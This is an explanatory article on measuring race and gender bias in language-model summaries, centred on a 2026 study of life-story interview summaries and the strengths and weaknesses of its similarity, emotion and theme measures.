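# Testing language models for race and gender bias through the summaries they write

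## Why a summary can show bias

A large language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to summarize interviews, care records, job applications and other text. Researchers test whether the summaries differ with the race or gender of the person described. They vary the information about race or gender that they give the model, then compare the summaries.

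A summary can be biased without containing a false statement. Take an invented speaker who gives this account:

> I left school at sixteen, when my father got ill, and worked nights in a warehouse to cover the rent. For two years I drank too much. At twenty-four I stopped, took evening classes in bookkeeping, and now I do the accounts for a building firm. On Sundays I cook for my mother and my two daughters.

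One accurate summary would be:

> The speaker left school at sixteen while their father was ill, worked nights to pay the rent, retrained as a bookkeeper and now does the accounts for a building firm.

Another would be:

> The speaker dropped out of school at sixteen, worked in a warehouse and drank too much for two years before moving into bookkeeping for a building firm.

The person seems dependable in the version that mentions the father's illness and troubled in the version that mentions the drinking. Much of this difference comes from content selection, the choice of which people, facts and events to include. Both versions leave out the Sunday cooking, for example. The rest comes from evaluative framing, wording that judges or characterises a person. For instance, "left school" and "dropped out of school" report the same event. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues,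 2026) describes the same two kinds of choice, about inclusion and wording, in model summaries of real life-story interviews.

Two summaries like these aren't evidence of bias by themselves, because every summary leaves things out. Evidence of bias would be a pattern across many such accounts, for example if the model wrote the drinking version more often when the text suggested the speaker was Black than when it suggested the speaker was white.

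### How a model writes a summary

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat this loop as the basis of all text generation. Summarising uses the same loop. The simplest method, according to teaching material from Stanford University, is to put the marker "tl;dr" after an article and let the model continue the text. Users now mostly write an instruction instead.

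A model usually chooses each token with a random draw, so two runs on the same document can differ. Suppose a summary has reached "The speaker left school at sixteen" and the most likely next words are "and" and "during". A run that draws "during" will probably go on to the father's illness, while a run that draws "and" may never mention it. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Low values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens and high values spread it out, as the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture explains. Subbiah and colleagues therefore treat each summary as one sample from a distribution, and they used five random seeds, the numbers that start the sequence of draws, to generate summaries of every interview. A researcher who compares one summary for a man with one for a woman cannot tell whether a difference comes from gender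 or from the random draws.

The kind of summary also affects how much room a model has for bias. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) defines an extractive summary as one that selects or rearranges words from the source. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, note that abstractive summaries have become the more common kind with language models. An extractive summary can still keep the drinking and omit the evening classes, but it cannot change "left" to "dropped out". An abstractive summary can be biased in both its selection and its wording, and it can also introduce hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support.

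### What the source document adds

Many bias tests use no source document. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several collections of paired prompts, such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in which one prompt fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. Other tests ask a model to invent a character or continue a conversation. If a model makes an invented nurse a woman, the tester has no record of the nurse to check that against and has to argue from how often it happens.

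A reader can check a summary against its source to see whether an event appears there, how much space the speaker gave it and which words the speaker used. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, point out that the source also limits which people and facts a model can work with, which might leave less room for new bias if the model stays faithful to the source. They doubt that findings from less constrained tasks carry over to summarization.

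Yes/no decisions are a closer comparison, because they too can start from a document. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested both decisions and summaries on the same 70 short texts. Each text was a request, such as for a mortgage or a visa, with points for and against. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. In the decision task, both models favoured women, younger applicants and some backgrounds, including African-American. For the summary task, Huijzer and Chen masked the demographic words in the summaries, then asked the yes/no question again using the masked summaries. They also measured sentiment and word overlap with the source. They found little bias in the summaries, apart from age differences for GPT-3.5 in English.

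So a biased decision does not imply a biased summary. The measures were coarse, though. A reader would notice if one summary said "left" and the other said "dropped out", even though that change might barely affect the probability of a yes.

*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) gives a more general reason to test models on the task itself. Across five models and five sets of prompts, the same model's fairness scores varied far more between prompt sets than scores varied between models.

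### Two kinds of harm

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, distinguish allocational harm from representational harm, as does most of this literature. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Of the 146 papers on bias that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. They argue that researchers should treat representational harm as serious even if it never leads to allocational harm.

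*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Under its definition a stereotype can be flattering, so a model whose summaries attributed "resilience" to every Black speaker would be stereotyping, even though the word is praise.

Some summaries can do both representational and allocational harm. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, gives the example of social workers who read a model's summary of a long care record. If the summary plays down a woman's illness, it misdescribes her, and she may also get less care. Researchers sometimes classify omissions differently. Steen and Markert count leaving a group out of news summaries as allocational, because its members lose visibility, while *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025)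 treats the loss of age information from medical summaries as representational. Comparing texts can show misdescription directly, but to show that someone lost a service, a researcher would also need to know what readers did with the summary.

### Two standards for an unbiased summary

To call a summary biased, a researcher needs a standard for what an unbiased one would contain. One standard is equal representation, which requires each group to appear equally often, whatever the source contains. The other is faithfulness without amplification, which requires a summary to reflect its source, including any imbalance, without making that imbalance worse.

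The two standards conflict whenever the source represents groups unequally. Suppose a news report mentions seven men and three women, all equally prominent, and the summary has room for four names. A common measure, the total variation distance, compares each group's share of the summary with its share under the chosen standard. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, so zero is a perfect match.

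| Names in the summary | Distance from equal shares (50/50) | Distance from the source (70/30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 men, 2 women | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 men, 1 woman | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 men | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Under equal representation, the summary names two men and two women. Each woman in the report then has a two in three chance of appearing, compared with two in seven for each man. Under faithfulness, the summary names three men and one woman, the closest four names can come to the report's 70/30 split. The all-male summary is the worst by both standards.

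*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, by default measures bias as distance from equal shares for each group. In its worked example, five male words and two female words give a score of 0.214. Steen and Markert object that a model could meet this standard only by correcting imbalances in its sources, which would make its summaries less faithful and probably less useful. They instead measure how far a summary departs from the balance in its source, and accept that a faithful summary will repeat any imbalance it finds there.

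Zhang and colleagues also prefer to follow the source, but they allow some deviation. They count a group as underrepresented when its share of the summary falls below 80% of its share of the source. They group the people whose opinions appear in the source, but the same calculation works for the people a text mentions. A summary that mentions three men and one woman would pass, since the women's share of 25% is above their threshold of 24%. A summary that mentions two men and two women would fail, because the men's share of 50% is below their threshold of 56%. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes both standards but does not recommend either.

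The choice between balancing groups and being faithful to the text matters most when a text mentions many people or collects many opinions. When one person tells a life story, there are no groups to balance, so faithfulness is the natural standard. The question is then whether models are equally faithful to Black and white speakers, and to men and women.

### Counterfactual fairness

Another approach asks what the model would have written had the person belonged to a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, worked this out for systems that predict or decide. A predictor is counterfactually fair to an individual if its output has the same probabilities in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to another group:

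$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

The equation must hold for every output $y$ and every alternative group $a'$. The person's actual group under a protected attribute, such as race, is $a$, and $x$ is everything else observed about the person. $\hat{Y}_{a}$ is the output with the attribute unchanged. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the output after setting the attribute to $a'$ and updating whatever else would change as a result, while the person's unobserved background factors stay the same.

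Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and members of one race also prefer them but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars then overcharges that race, even though its data doesn't include race. Summaries have the same problem, because deleting the word "Black" from a transcript leaves the dialect, the names and the events, and a model may respond to any of them.

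Tests on text simplify the definition. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) require that the output stay the same for a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. The original definition holds constant only what the attribute does not cause. If the invented speaker had been of another gender, they might never have had the warehouse job, but a counterfactual pair keeps the job and changes only the pronoun. Some critics doubt that a change of race makes sense as a counterfactual.

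The definition is also harder to apply to a summary than to a score. Two insurance premiums are either equal or not, as Rickman notes, but two summaries can differ in length, order and hundreds of words. Some differences are harmless, as in Bouchard's example of two outputs that differ only in saying "he drove his car to work" or "she drove her car to work". He recommends masking such words before comparing outputs. Random sampling can also produce different summaries from the same input. The formula compares probabilities, so one mismatched pair of summaries does not violate it.

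Researchers compare outputs that don't match exactly by accepting approximate equality or by converting the text into a number. Parziale and colleagues require the two outputs to reach a similarity threshold, which the tester must choose. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) compares the distributions of sentiment scores, which rate how positive a text is, but two summaries with the same score can report different events.

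Writing the paired inputs is difficult too. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that removing references to an identity often required major edits, which made it hard to tell whether the meaning had stayed the same. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* limited its counterfactual tests to classification, question answering and retrieval, because it was easier to ensure the changes were valid in those tasks.

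### Four ways a cue reaches the model

A cue is anything in the input that indicates race or gender. Explicit cues are statements of race or gender in the prompt or the document. Implicit cues are details from which a model can infer them, such as a name, a pronoun, a way of speaking or an event in the story. Researchers have supplied cues in four ways, each of which holds something different fixed.

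A researcher can give the model a transcript of the speaker's own words, with no cues about race or gender beyond those already implicit in it. This is the closest test to ordinary use, but the transcripts differ in many other ways because the speakers have lived different lives. The researcher therefore compares each summary with its own transcript and checks whether the two differ more for some groups than for others.

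A researcher can label the speaker's race and gender by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "The speaker is a white woman," while leaving the transcript unchanged. The researcher then compares the summary with a baseline made without that sentence. Any consistent change comes from the label, though the added sentence may also lead the model to treat race and gender as relevant to the summary.

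The rewritten document keeps the same events in the same order but changes the names, pronouns and titles. In one care record from Rickman's study, "Mrs Smith" becomes "Mr Smith" and "woman" becomes "man". The original and the rewritten version form a counterfactual pair if nothing else changes and the story remains plausible.

One test changes only the **name** attached to the text. This is the smallest of the four changes, and it works only if the model links the name to the intended group.

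Measured bias can differ depending on whether the text states an applicant's gender and background or only implies them through a name. In Huijzer and Chen's yes/no task, GPT-4o's preference for women over men in English was 0.107 with a statement and 0.007 with a name, on a log-odds scale where zero means no preference. Its preference for Moroccan over European-American applicants was instead larger with a name, at 0.206 compared with 0.007 with a statement.

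Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They measured how far each cue moved a model's answers from those it gave with no cue. For the same type of cue, the shifts for Black and white users were almost identical (average correlation 0.98). For users of the same race, the correlation between different types of cue was only 0.66. How the researchers signalled race therefore changed the answers more than which race they signalled. Their models answered with a yes, a no or a salary figure, so the results may not carry over to summaries. Even so, a finding based only on names needs checking before anyone extends it to labels or natural speech.

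## Comparing a summary with the speaker's own words

Psychologists who study life stories mostly analyse them by hand. In inductive thematic analysis, a common method, they mark recurring ideas in interview transcripts and build a list of themes that they did not fix in advance. A study can require close reading of hundreds of pages, which limits how many people it can include. A language model that summarises interviews and names their themes would make larger studies possible. *American Life Histories*, for example, combines human readers with language models to look for sources of meaning in over 1,400 life narratives that a team of writers collected from older Americans in the 1930s.

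In an April 2026 study, Subbiah and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and psychologists, examined how using a model would affect the conclusions of this kind of research. Some summaries badly distorted the speaker's story. One man talked about doing well at school and later sliding into addiction, which he connected to his family. The summary left out his early success and described his entire life as revolving around addiction. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with little positive contact with white people, and a model summarised this as a "hatred for white people".

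Human readers' backgrounds and experiences, relative to those of the speaker, also affect what they find in a story. Qualitative researchers call this positionality, and many papers include a statement about it. In *I want to lift my people up*, Mayukha, Guzman and colleagues (2024) studied how Black Americans bring up race when they tell their life stories. Their statement describes the first author as an Indian American woman in her late twenties who had organised community dialogues about race, and the fourth as a white man in his late sixties who grew up in a segregated midwestern city. The researchers also note that three of them chose the race-related keywords that determined which parts of the interviews the team analysed, and that other people might have chosen different ones.

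Because a model has no upbringing to describe, Subbiah and colleagues propose a "positionality portrait", a chart of how a model's summaries change the stories of different groups of people.

### The interviews, the models and the prompt

The transcripts come from the Foley Longitudinal Study of Adulthood, for which Northwestern University recruited 163 Black and white adults in and around Chicago. The first round of interviews took place between 2008 and 2010, when the participants were in their fifties. Interviewers began by asking them to think of their life as a book and go through its chapters, and Subbiah and colleagues used only this section. They dropped the interviews in which their program could not find the section and the three participants who gave their race as "interracial" or "other". This left 154 interviews, averaging 3,497 words, of which the participant spoke 3,045. The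 interviews have never been online, so they cannot have been in the models' training data.

Women made up 64% of the participants, and 57% of participants were white and 43% Black. The four groups formed by race and gender are very uneven in size. Mayukha and colleagues studied interviews with 70 Black participants, of whom 27%, or about 19, were men, so every finding about Black men is based on at most 19 life stories.

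Subbiah and colleagues could not use commercial models that run on a company's servers because of the agreement that protects the participants' privacy. They instead ran three open models on their own secure hardware: Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results demonstrate the method more than they show how the models people use now behave.

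The researchers asked the model for a summary of five to seven sentences focused on the question "How does this person find meaning in life?" They also asked for a list of the person's core values, which they used as themes in a separate test with stated labels. They gave the model both sides of the conversation but compared its summary only with what the participant had said.

These baseline summaries were made without a stated label, but some speakers mentioned race themselves. Mayukha and colleagues found at least one race-related word in each of the 70 full interviews, although the interviewers never asked about race. Of the 460 scenes that contained such words, 118 were in the life chapters. The baseline comparison therefore mixes implicit cues, such as "wig" and "Baptist", with some explicit ones, such as "African American".

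### Measuring wording and meaning

To see how close the summaries stay to the speakers, Subbiah and colleagues compute an average similarity for each group:

$$\text{sim}(D_c)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}\left(\frac{1}{|\hat{S}_d|}\sum_{\hat{s}\in\hat{S}_d} f(\hat{s},d)\right)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of transcripts from group $c$, such as Black women, and $d$ is one transcript. The set $\hat{S}_d$ contains the baseline summaries of that transcript, normally five, and $f$ measures how similar a summary is to the transcript. The inner sum averages over one person's summaries and the outer sum averages over people, so everyone in the group counts equally.

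One choice for $f$ is ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words. *ROUGE* (2004) presents them as a way to compare a machine's summary with ideal summaries written by people. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Subbiah and colleagues had no ideal summaries, so they compared each summary with the transcript. They used the precision version of the score, which is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the transcript.

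The invented bookkeeper from the previous section said "I left school at sixteen". Of the six words in "The speaker left school at sixteen", only "speaker" is missing from the bookkeeper's account, so the ROUGE-1 precision is 5/6, or 0.83. In "The speaker dropped out of school at sixteen", four of the eight words are missing, so the precision falls to 0.50. The harsher wording lowers the score here because the account is only a few lines long. In a transcript of 3,000 words, "out" and "of" would almost certainly appear somewhere, and "dropped" may well appear in another context.

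Precision also doesn't measure omissions. Leaving out the father's illness would not lower a summary's score, because the score is based only on the words in the summary. The summary that left out the man's early success could have received a high score.

The other choice for $f$ is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed to recognise paraphrases. They give the example of comparing two sentences with "people like foreign cars". Older scores based on matching words prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore first uses a language model to convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then finds, for each token in the summary, the most similar token in the source, and averages these best matches:

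$$P_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|\hat{s}|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in\hat{s}}\;\max_{x\in d}\;\mathbf{x}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

The bold letters are the embeddings of the source token $x$ and the summary token $\hat{x}$. Each has length one, so their product reaches its maximum of 1 when they point in the same direction. "Dropped" might match "left" fairly well, so a change of wording like this lowers BERTScore less than it lowers ROUGE.

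Long transcripts are a problem for BERTScore. According to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the documentation of the standard software, the usual models cannot handle more than 510 tokens, and the program cuts off anything beyond that. That would leave roughly the first 400 words of these interviews, which average 3,000. Most people begin a life story with their childhood, so the score would depend heavily on how much of the summary was about childhood. Subbiah and colleagues do not say which model they used for BERTScore or whether they split the transcripts.

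The score itself can also be biased. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) compared the sentence "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk" with two versions in which "she" or "he" replaced the second "the clerk". Nothing in the sentence indicates the clerk's gender, yet the version with "she" scored 70 out of 100 on BERTScore and the version with "he" scored 39. Over 396 such pairs, the average gap was between 7 and 21 points for five scores based on language models, and under 1.3 points for scores based on matching words. The model-based scores also showed more racial bias than the word-matching scores.

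In a life story, the speaker says "I", while the summary says "she" or "he". A woman's and a man's BERTScores could therefore differ even if they gave the same account and received the same summary apart from the pronouns. Masking the pronouns before scoring would show how much of a gender gap comes from them.

### Measuring emotion, warmth and competence

A summary can preserve a speaker's meaning but sound happier or more forceful than the speaker did. To check for this, Subbiah and colleagues use three tools that score a text based on its words.

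LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program with lists of words for categories such as family, work, leisure and anger. It counts the words from each list and divides by the length of the text, as *Longitudinal Changes in Psychological States in Online Health Community Members* describes. Its designers assumed that the way people talk reflects part of their personality, according to *The inner critical voice among university students and patients with depression*. That assumption fits a transcript better than a summary because most of the words in a summary are the model's.

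The second tool is a list of about 20,000 English words that people have rated for valence, arousal and dominance. "Happy" has high valence and "sad" low, "excited" has high arousal and "bored" low, and "powerful" has high dominance and "weak" low. A text's score on each dimension is the average rating of its words.

The third tool uses word embeddings to place a text on separate scales for warmth and competence. These are the two dimensions of the Stereotype Content Model, a psychological theory of how people stereotype groups. For instance, people may see a group as kind but not very capable, or the reverse.

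None of the three tools accounts for grammar, so "My father was never happy" counts as containing a happy word. They also cannot easily separate tone from topic. A summary that mentions a mother and a church may score as warmer than one that mentions a warehouse, even if it describes the people in it coldly.

The researchers score the transcript and its summaries, and calculate the relative change for each speaker:

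$$\frac{2(m-f)}{|m|+|f|}$$

In this formula, $f$ is the transcript's score and $m$ is the mean score of its summaries. The result is positive if the summaries raise the attribute and negative if they lower it. It lies between −2 and 2. A group's result is the average over its members.

Suppose family words make up 2% of a transcript and 4% of its summaries. The change is 2(4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If another category rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the change is 2(0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1), or 1.0. The second result is larger, even though the category rose by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2 for family words, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two percentages.

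Rare words can therefore dominate the comparison. Suppose a category makes up 0.1% of a 3,000-word transcript, which is three words. If none of the five summaries contains a word from the category, the change is −2, the lowest possible. If each summary has 150 words and exactly one is from the category, the share is 0.67% and the change is about 1.5, so a single word per summary turns an extreme decrease into a large increase.

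Scores that can be negative, such as a position on the warmth line, have a related problem near zero. A change from −0.01 to 0.01 is tiny, but the formula gives it its maximum value, 2.

### What the three models did

Word overlap was similar for all four groups in all three models. BERTScore differed between the groups, and the pattern varied by model. The table shows the differences that Subbiah and colleagues attribute to a named model.

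| Measure | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | Similar for all groups | Similar for all groups | Similar for all groups |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | White men above Black men and Black women | White men above white women | Black men below every other group |
| Warmth | Larger rise for Black men and Black women | Larger rise for Black men | Larger rise for Black men |
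| Dominance | Larger rise for Black men | Larger rise for Black men | None reported |

White men's stories also became more positive in valence and had the largest relative increases in competence. Subbiah and colleagues link the warmth and competence results to older research in which Americans stereotyped Black people and women as warm but less competent.

In the LIWC categories, words about family and social life rose more for white speakers than for Black speakers, and often least for Black men. The researchers report that the summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. Because the summaries did not attribute more values such as hard work or perseverance to Black women, the researchers suggest that the extra work words reflect the more strenuous side of these women's lives. A count of work words cannot establish this, because it rises in the same way whether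 a summary describes a promotion or a double shift.

Most scores went up from transcript to summary in every group. Subbiah and colleagues attribute this to summaries being denser than speech, since they leave out filler phrases like "you know" and "and then". The groups differ in how much their scores rose, but the researchers say that many of these differences are small. They think some of the models might be "good enough" in practice.

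A positionality portrait shows these results for one model as a grid of coloured tiles. Each tile represents one measure and one demographic group. The tile is dark green if the summaries raised the measure more for that group than for each of the other three, a lighter green if they raised it more than for only one or two of them, and grey otherwise. Only statistically significant differences count. Tiles for themes use a different colour scheme, in which red marks a decrease when the prompt states the speaker's race and gender.

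The shade of green therefore shows how many other groups a group exceeded, not how large the differences were. A grey tile can mean that the measure stayed the same for that group, that it rose as much as it did for everyone else, or that there was a real difference the test could not detect among so few people. This last possibility is most likely for Black men.

### How firm the differences are

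The significance test was a bootstrap, which generally means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original data, with some speakers appearing more than once and others not at all, and checking how often the difference between the groups keeps its direction. Subbiah and colleagues drew 5,000 samples and required 95% confidence.

Their tests were one-sided, so each checked only whether one group scored higher than another. Colouring a portrait requires comparing each of the four groups with the other three, which takes 12 tests for each measure. There are eight measures apart from the LIWC categories: two versions of ROUGE, BERTScore, valence, arousal, dominance, warmth and competence. With three models, that makes 288 tests. If the groups did not differ at all, about 14 of these would come out significant at the 5% level, and the many LIWC categories would add more. The researchers mention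 no correction for this.

Agreement between the three models is some reassurance, since warmth for Black men would rarely stand out in all three by chance alone. But the models summarised the same transcripts, so if a few of the 19 or fewer Black men told unusually tender stories, all three models would have had the same unusual material. Producing five summaries of each story reduces the effect of random sampling by the model, but it doesn't add any speakers.

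The researchers describe their test as paired, but it is also unclear what they paired. A paired test compares measurements that belong together, such as a patient's blood pressure before and after treatment. A summary and its transcript belong together in this way, and the formula for relative change already uses this pairing. Because a Black man and a white woman who each told their own story are not a pair, the groups should be compared with a test for independent samples.

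### Different people told different stories

A significant difference between the groups could still have several explanations. The model might respond to signs of race or gender in the transcript, which is what most people would mean by bias. The groups might also differ in what they talked about, how long they talked or how they spoke. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline theme counts combine real differences between the speakers with possible model bias.

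Comparing each summary with its own transcript removes part of the problem. If one speaker talks about family far more than another, a matching difference between their summaries will not count as amplification. An example about length shows that some of the problem remains.

Suppose two people each use 60 family words, one in an interview of 2,000 words and the other in an interview of 4,000. Family words make up 3% of the shorter transcript and 1.5% of the longer one. A model writes the same summary for both people, and 6% of its words are family words. The change is 0.67 for the first speaker and 1.2 for the second. If one group tended to give longer answers, the model would appear to amplify family words more for that group, even though it wrote the same summary for everyone.

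The same thing happens with tone. Models tend to write in an upbeat style. If a model gave every summary a valence of 0.70, it would raise the valence more for a speaker who started at 0.55 than for one who started at 0.60 (log ratios of 0.24 and 0.15). The sadder speaker's story has changed more, which might matter to a psychologist, but the difference arises because the model writes about everyone in the same way.

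The prompt asks how the person finds meaning in life, which further complicates the comparison. Two men might spend equal time on their families and their jobs, but one says his daughters are the point of everything and the other says the shop he built is. A faithful answer to the prompt will increase family words for the first man and work words for the second. If people in one group name family more often, faithful summaries will produce a gap between the groups.

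This could partly explain the warmth. Mayukha and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Black Americans tend to score higher than white Americans on generativity, a commitment to caring for future generations. They also found that "community of care", a sense of belonging to a family, church or neighbourhood that looks after its members, was among the main racial themes in the Foley interviews. A summary of what gives such a speaker's life meaning would naturally be warm.

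The interviews may have affected the groups differently. Eight of the nine interviewers were white, and Mayukha and colleagues warn that their findings largely describe how Black participants talk about race to a white person. White participants mostly spoke to someone of their own race. Anything a speaker left unsaid because of the interviewer's race is missing from the transcript, so comparing the transcript with the summary cannot reveal it.

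A useful control would be to have people summarise the same transcripts from the same prompt. If their summaries also became warmer for Black men, the stories or the measures would probably be the cause, but if only the models' summaries did, the case for model bias would be much stronger. Subbiah and colleagues print one human summary as an illustration but do not use human summaries to compare the groups. Researchers could also match speakers by length and topic, although with so few Black men they would find few good matches.

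A psychologist who plans to compare Black and white life stories through summaries has a problem if the summaries change one group's stories more, whatever the reason. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that these models are less suitable for such comparisons, which they can do without knowing the cause. Claiming that the models treat speakers differently because of their race or gender would require knowing it.

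### Dialect and the measures

Some of the Black participants may have spoken African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammatical rules. A speaker might say "she at work" without "is", or "he be running" to mean that he runs habitually. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) stress that many African Americans use this variety, but not all do, and that other people use it too. They found that the six language models they tested had more trouble interpreting and producing it than White Mainstream English, the variety that American schools teach as standard.

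Subbiah and colleagues offer this as a reason for Black speakers' lower BERTScores. It cannot be the whole explanation, because white women often scored as low as Black men and women. The researchers suggest that white men's overrepresentation in American training data may also contribute.

Dialect can also distort the measures when the model has understood everything. Deas and colleagues asked speakers of African American English to rewrite short texts in White Mainstream English while keeping the meaning and tone, which produced 346 pairs that should be equivalent. The pairs' average word overlap (ROUGE-1) was 77.4 out of 100, with 84.1 for recorded interviews and 71.4 for focus groups about grief in Harlem. A faithful summary in standard English would lose overlap in the same way, and a researcher could mistake that loss for a failure to respect the speaker's own words.

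Given this, the similarity in word overlap between Black and white speakers in the life-story study is surprising. The participants may have used few dialect features in a formal interview with a white stranger. The professional transcribers may have standardised the grammar, or the transcripts may be so long that nearly every common word in a summary counts as a match under ROUGE. Nobody has reported how much African American English the transcripts contain, so it is hard to say how far dialect affected any of the results.

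Dialect is also hard to separate from topic. Deas and colleagues cite research showing that African American speakers may use more of the dialect's grammatical features when they discuss race-related topics. The passages with the strongest dialect could therefore be the ones about racism or Black identity, and if a model summarized them badly, either the grammar or the subject could be the cause.

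Counts based on word lists can be hard to compare. In the paired texts, words from a standard list of offensive words appeared an average of 0.33 times per text in the original versions and 0.25 times in the rewritten ones, even though the writers had tried to preserve the tone. For interview speech, the figures were 0.16 and 0.09. The same count can also mean different things for different groups. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* cites evidence from social media that frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in white people but not in Black people.

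*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of misread emotion. The researchers collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of African American English. For that half, they used only the judgements of three African American annotators who spoke the dialect. They tested several automatic emotion detectors, including SpanEmo, a popular one. Among tweets that the annotators had not found angry, SpanEmo detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Profanity influenced both the detectors and annotators from outside the community more than it influenced the African American annotators. The size of the error may be quite different in the Foley interviews, because tweets are much shorter and blunter than life stories, and SpanEmo is a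 trained classifier, while LIWC is a list of words.

If the tools rate a Black speaker's transcript as less warm than it is, a summary in standard English will appear to add warmth that the speaker had already expressed. This kind of error could contribute to the larger rise in warmth for Black men in the life-story results. It does not explain the valence result well, because it would make Black speakers' stories seem to gain the most positivity, but the study found the largest gain among white men.

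## Stating the speaker's race and gender and comparing the themes

Subbiah and colleagues ran a second comparison to separate how a model treats the speakers from differences in their stories. They added one sentence labelling the speaker below each transcript, such as "The interviewee is a Black woman", and compared the resulting summaries with the baseline summaries of the same interview.

This time they looked at themes, taken from the list of "core values" in each output. For one woman, who had left her job as a secretary to raise three children, Llama-8B listed family, hard work, determination, gratitude, resilience, personal growth, simplicity and contentment. A transcript has no such list, so checking a theme against it requires reading it. Comparing two lists that a model made from the same transcript avoids that work.

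### Counting a change in themes

The shift in a theme $t$ for a group of speakers is:

$$\text{theme}(t,D_c)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[t\in \hat{T}_{d,\text{label}}\big]-\mathbb{1}\big[t\in \hat{T}_{d,\text{base}}\big]\Big)$$

As before, $D_c$ is the set of transcripts from group $c$, and $d$ is one transcript. $\hat{T}_{d,\text{label}}$ contains every theme that appears in at least one of the labelled summaries (normally five) of that transcript, and $\hat{T}_{d,\text{base}}$ does the same for the baseline summaries. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the theme is in the set and 0 if it is not. The shift is the share of transcripts whose labelled summaries include the theme, minus the share whose baseline summaries include it.

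Suppose a group has four members and the theme is resilience:

| Interview | In any baseline list? | In any labelled list? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | Yes | No | −1 |
| D | No | Yes | +1 |

Resilience appears in three of the four interviews at baseline and in two of the four with the label, so the shift is −0.25. The label changed the result for three of the four people, but one gain cancelled one of the two losses. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, address this problem in a benchmark that adds a second attribute, such as age, to test items that already mention one. For items with a correct answer, they report separately how often the addition turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often it does the reverse. Themes have no correct answers, but a researcher could still report gains and losses separately.

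Pooling five lists also understates changes in a model's common themes and exaggerates changes in its rare ones. If a theme has a probability $p$ of appearing in one list, its probability of appearing in at least one of five is $1-(1-p)^5$. Suppose the label lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6. The pooled probability falls only from 0.99999 to 0.990, an expected shift of −0.01. If the label instead raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.15, the pooled probability rises from 0.23 to 0.56, an expected shift of +0.33.

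The published results may not have this problem. The study's chart captions describe an average over the five runs, and the text refers to the percentage of summaries that name a theme. By that count, the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would score −0.30. That count would be better, and it would also handle missing lists better. The researchers discarded any output that lacked either the summary or the core values, which could leave some interviews with fewer than five lists. A theme with a 30% chance of appearing in each list appears at least once in 83% of sets of five but only 76% of sets of four. If a label made incomplete outputs more common, themes would seem rarer under that label when the lists are pooled.

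### Which themes changed

With Llama-8B, stating the speaker's race and gender made hard work a more common theme for white men and a less common one for white women. With Llama-3B, perseverance became less common for Black women. In all three models, self-awareness, personal growth or growth became less common for Black men.

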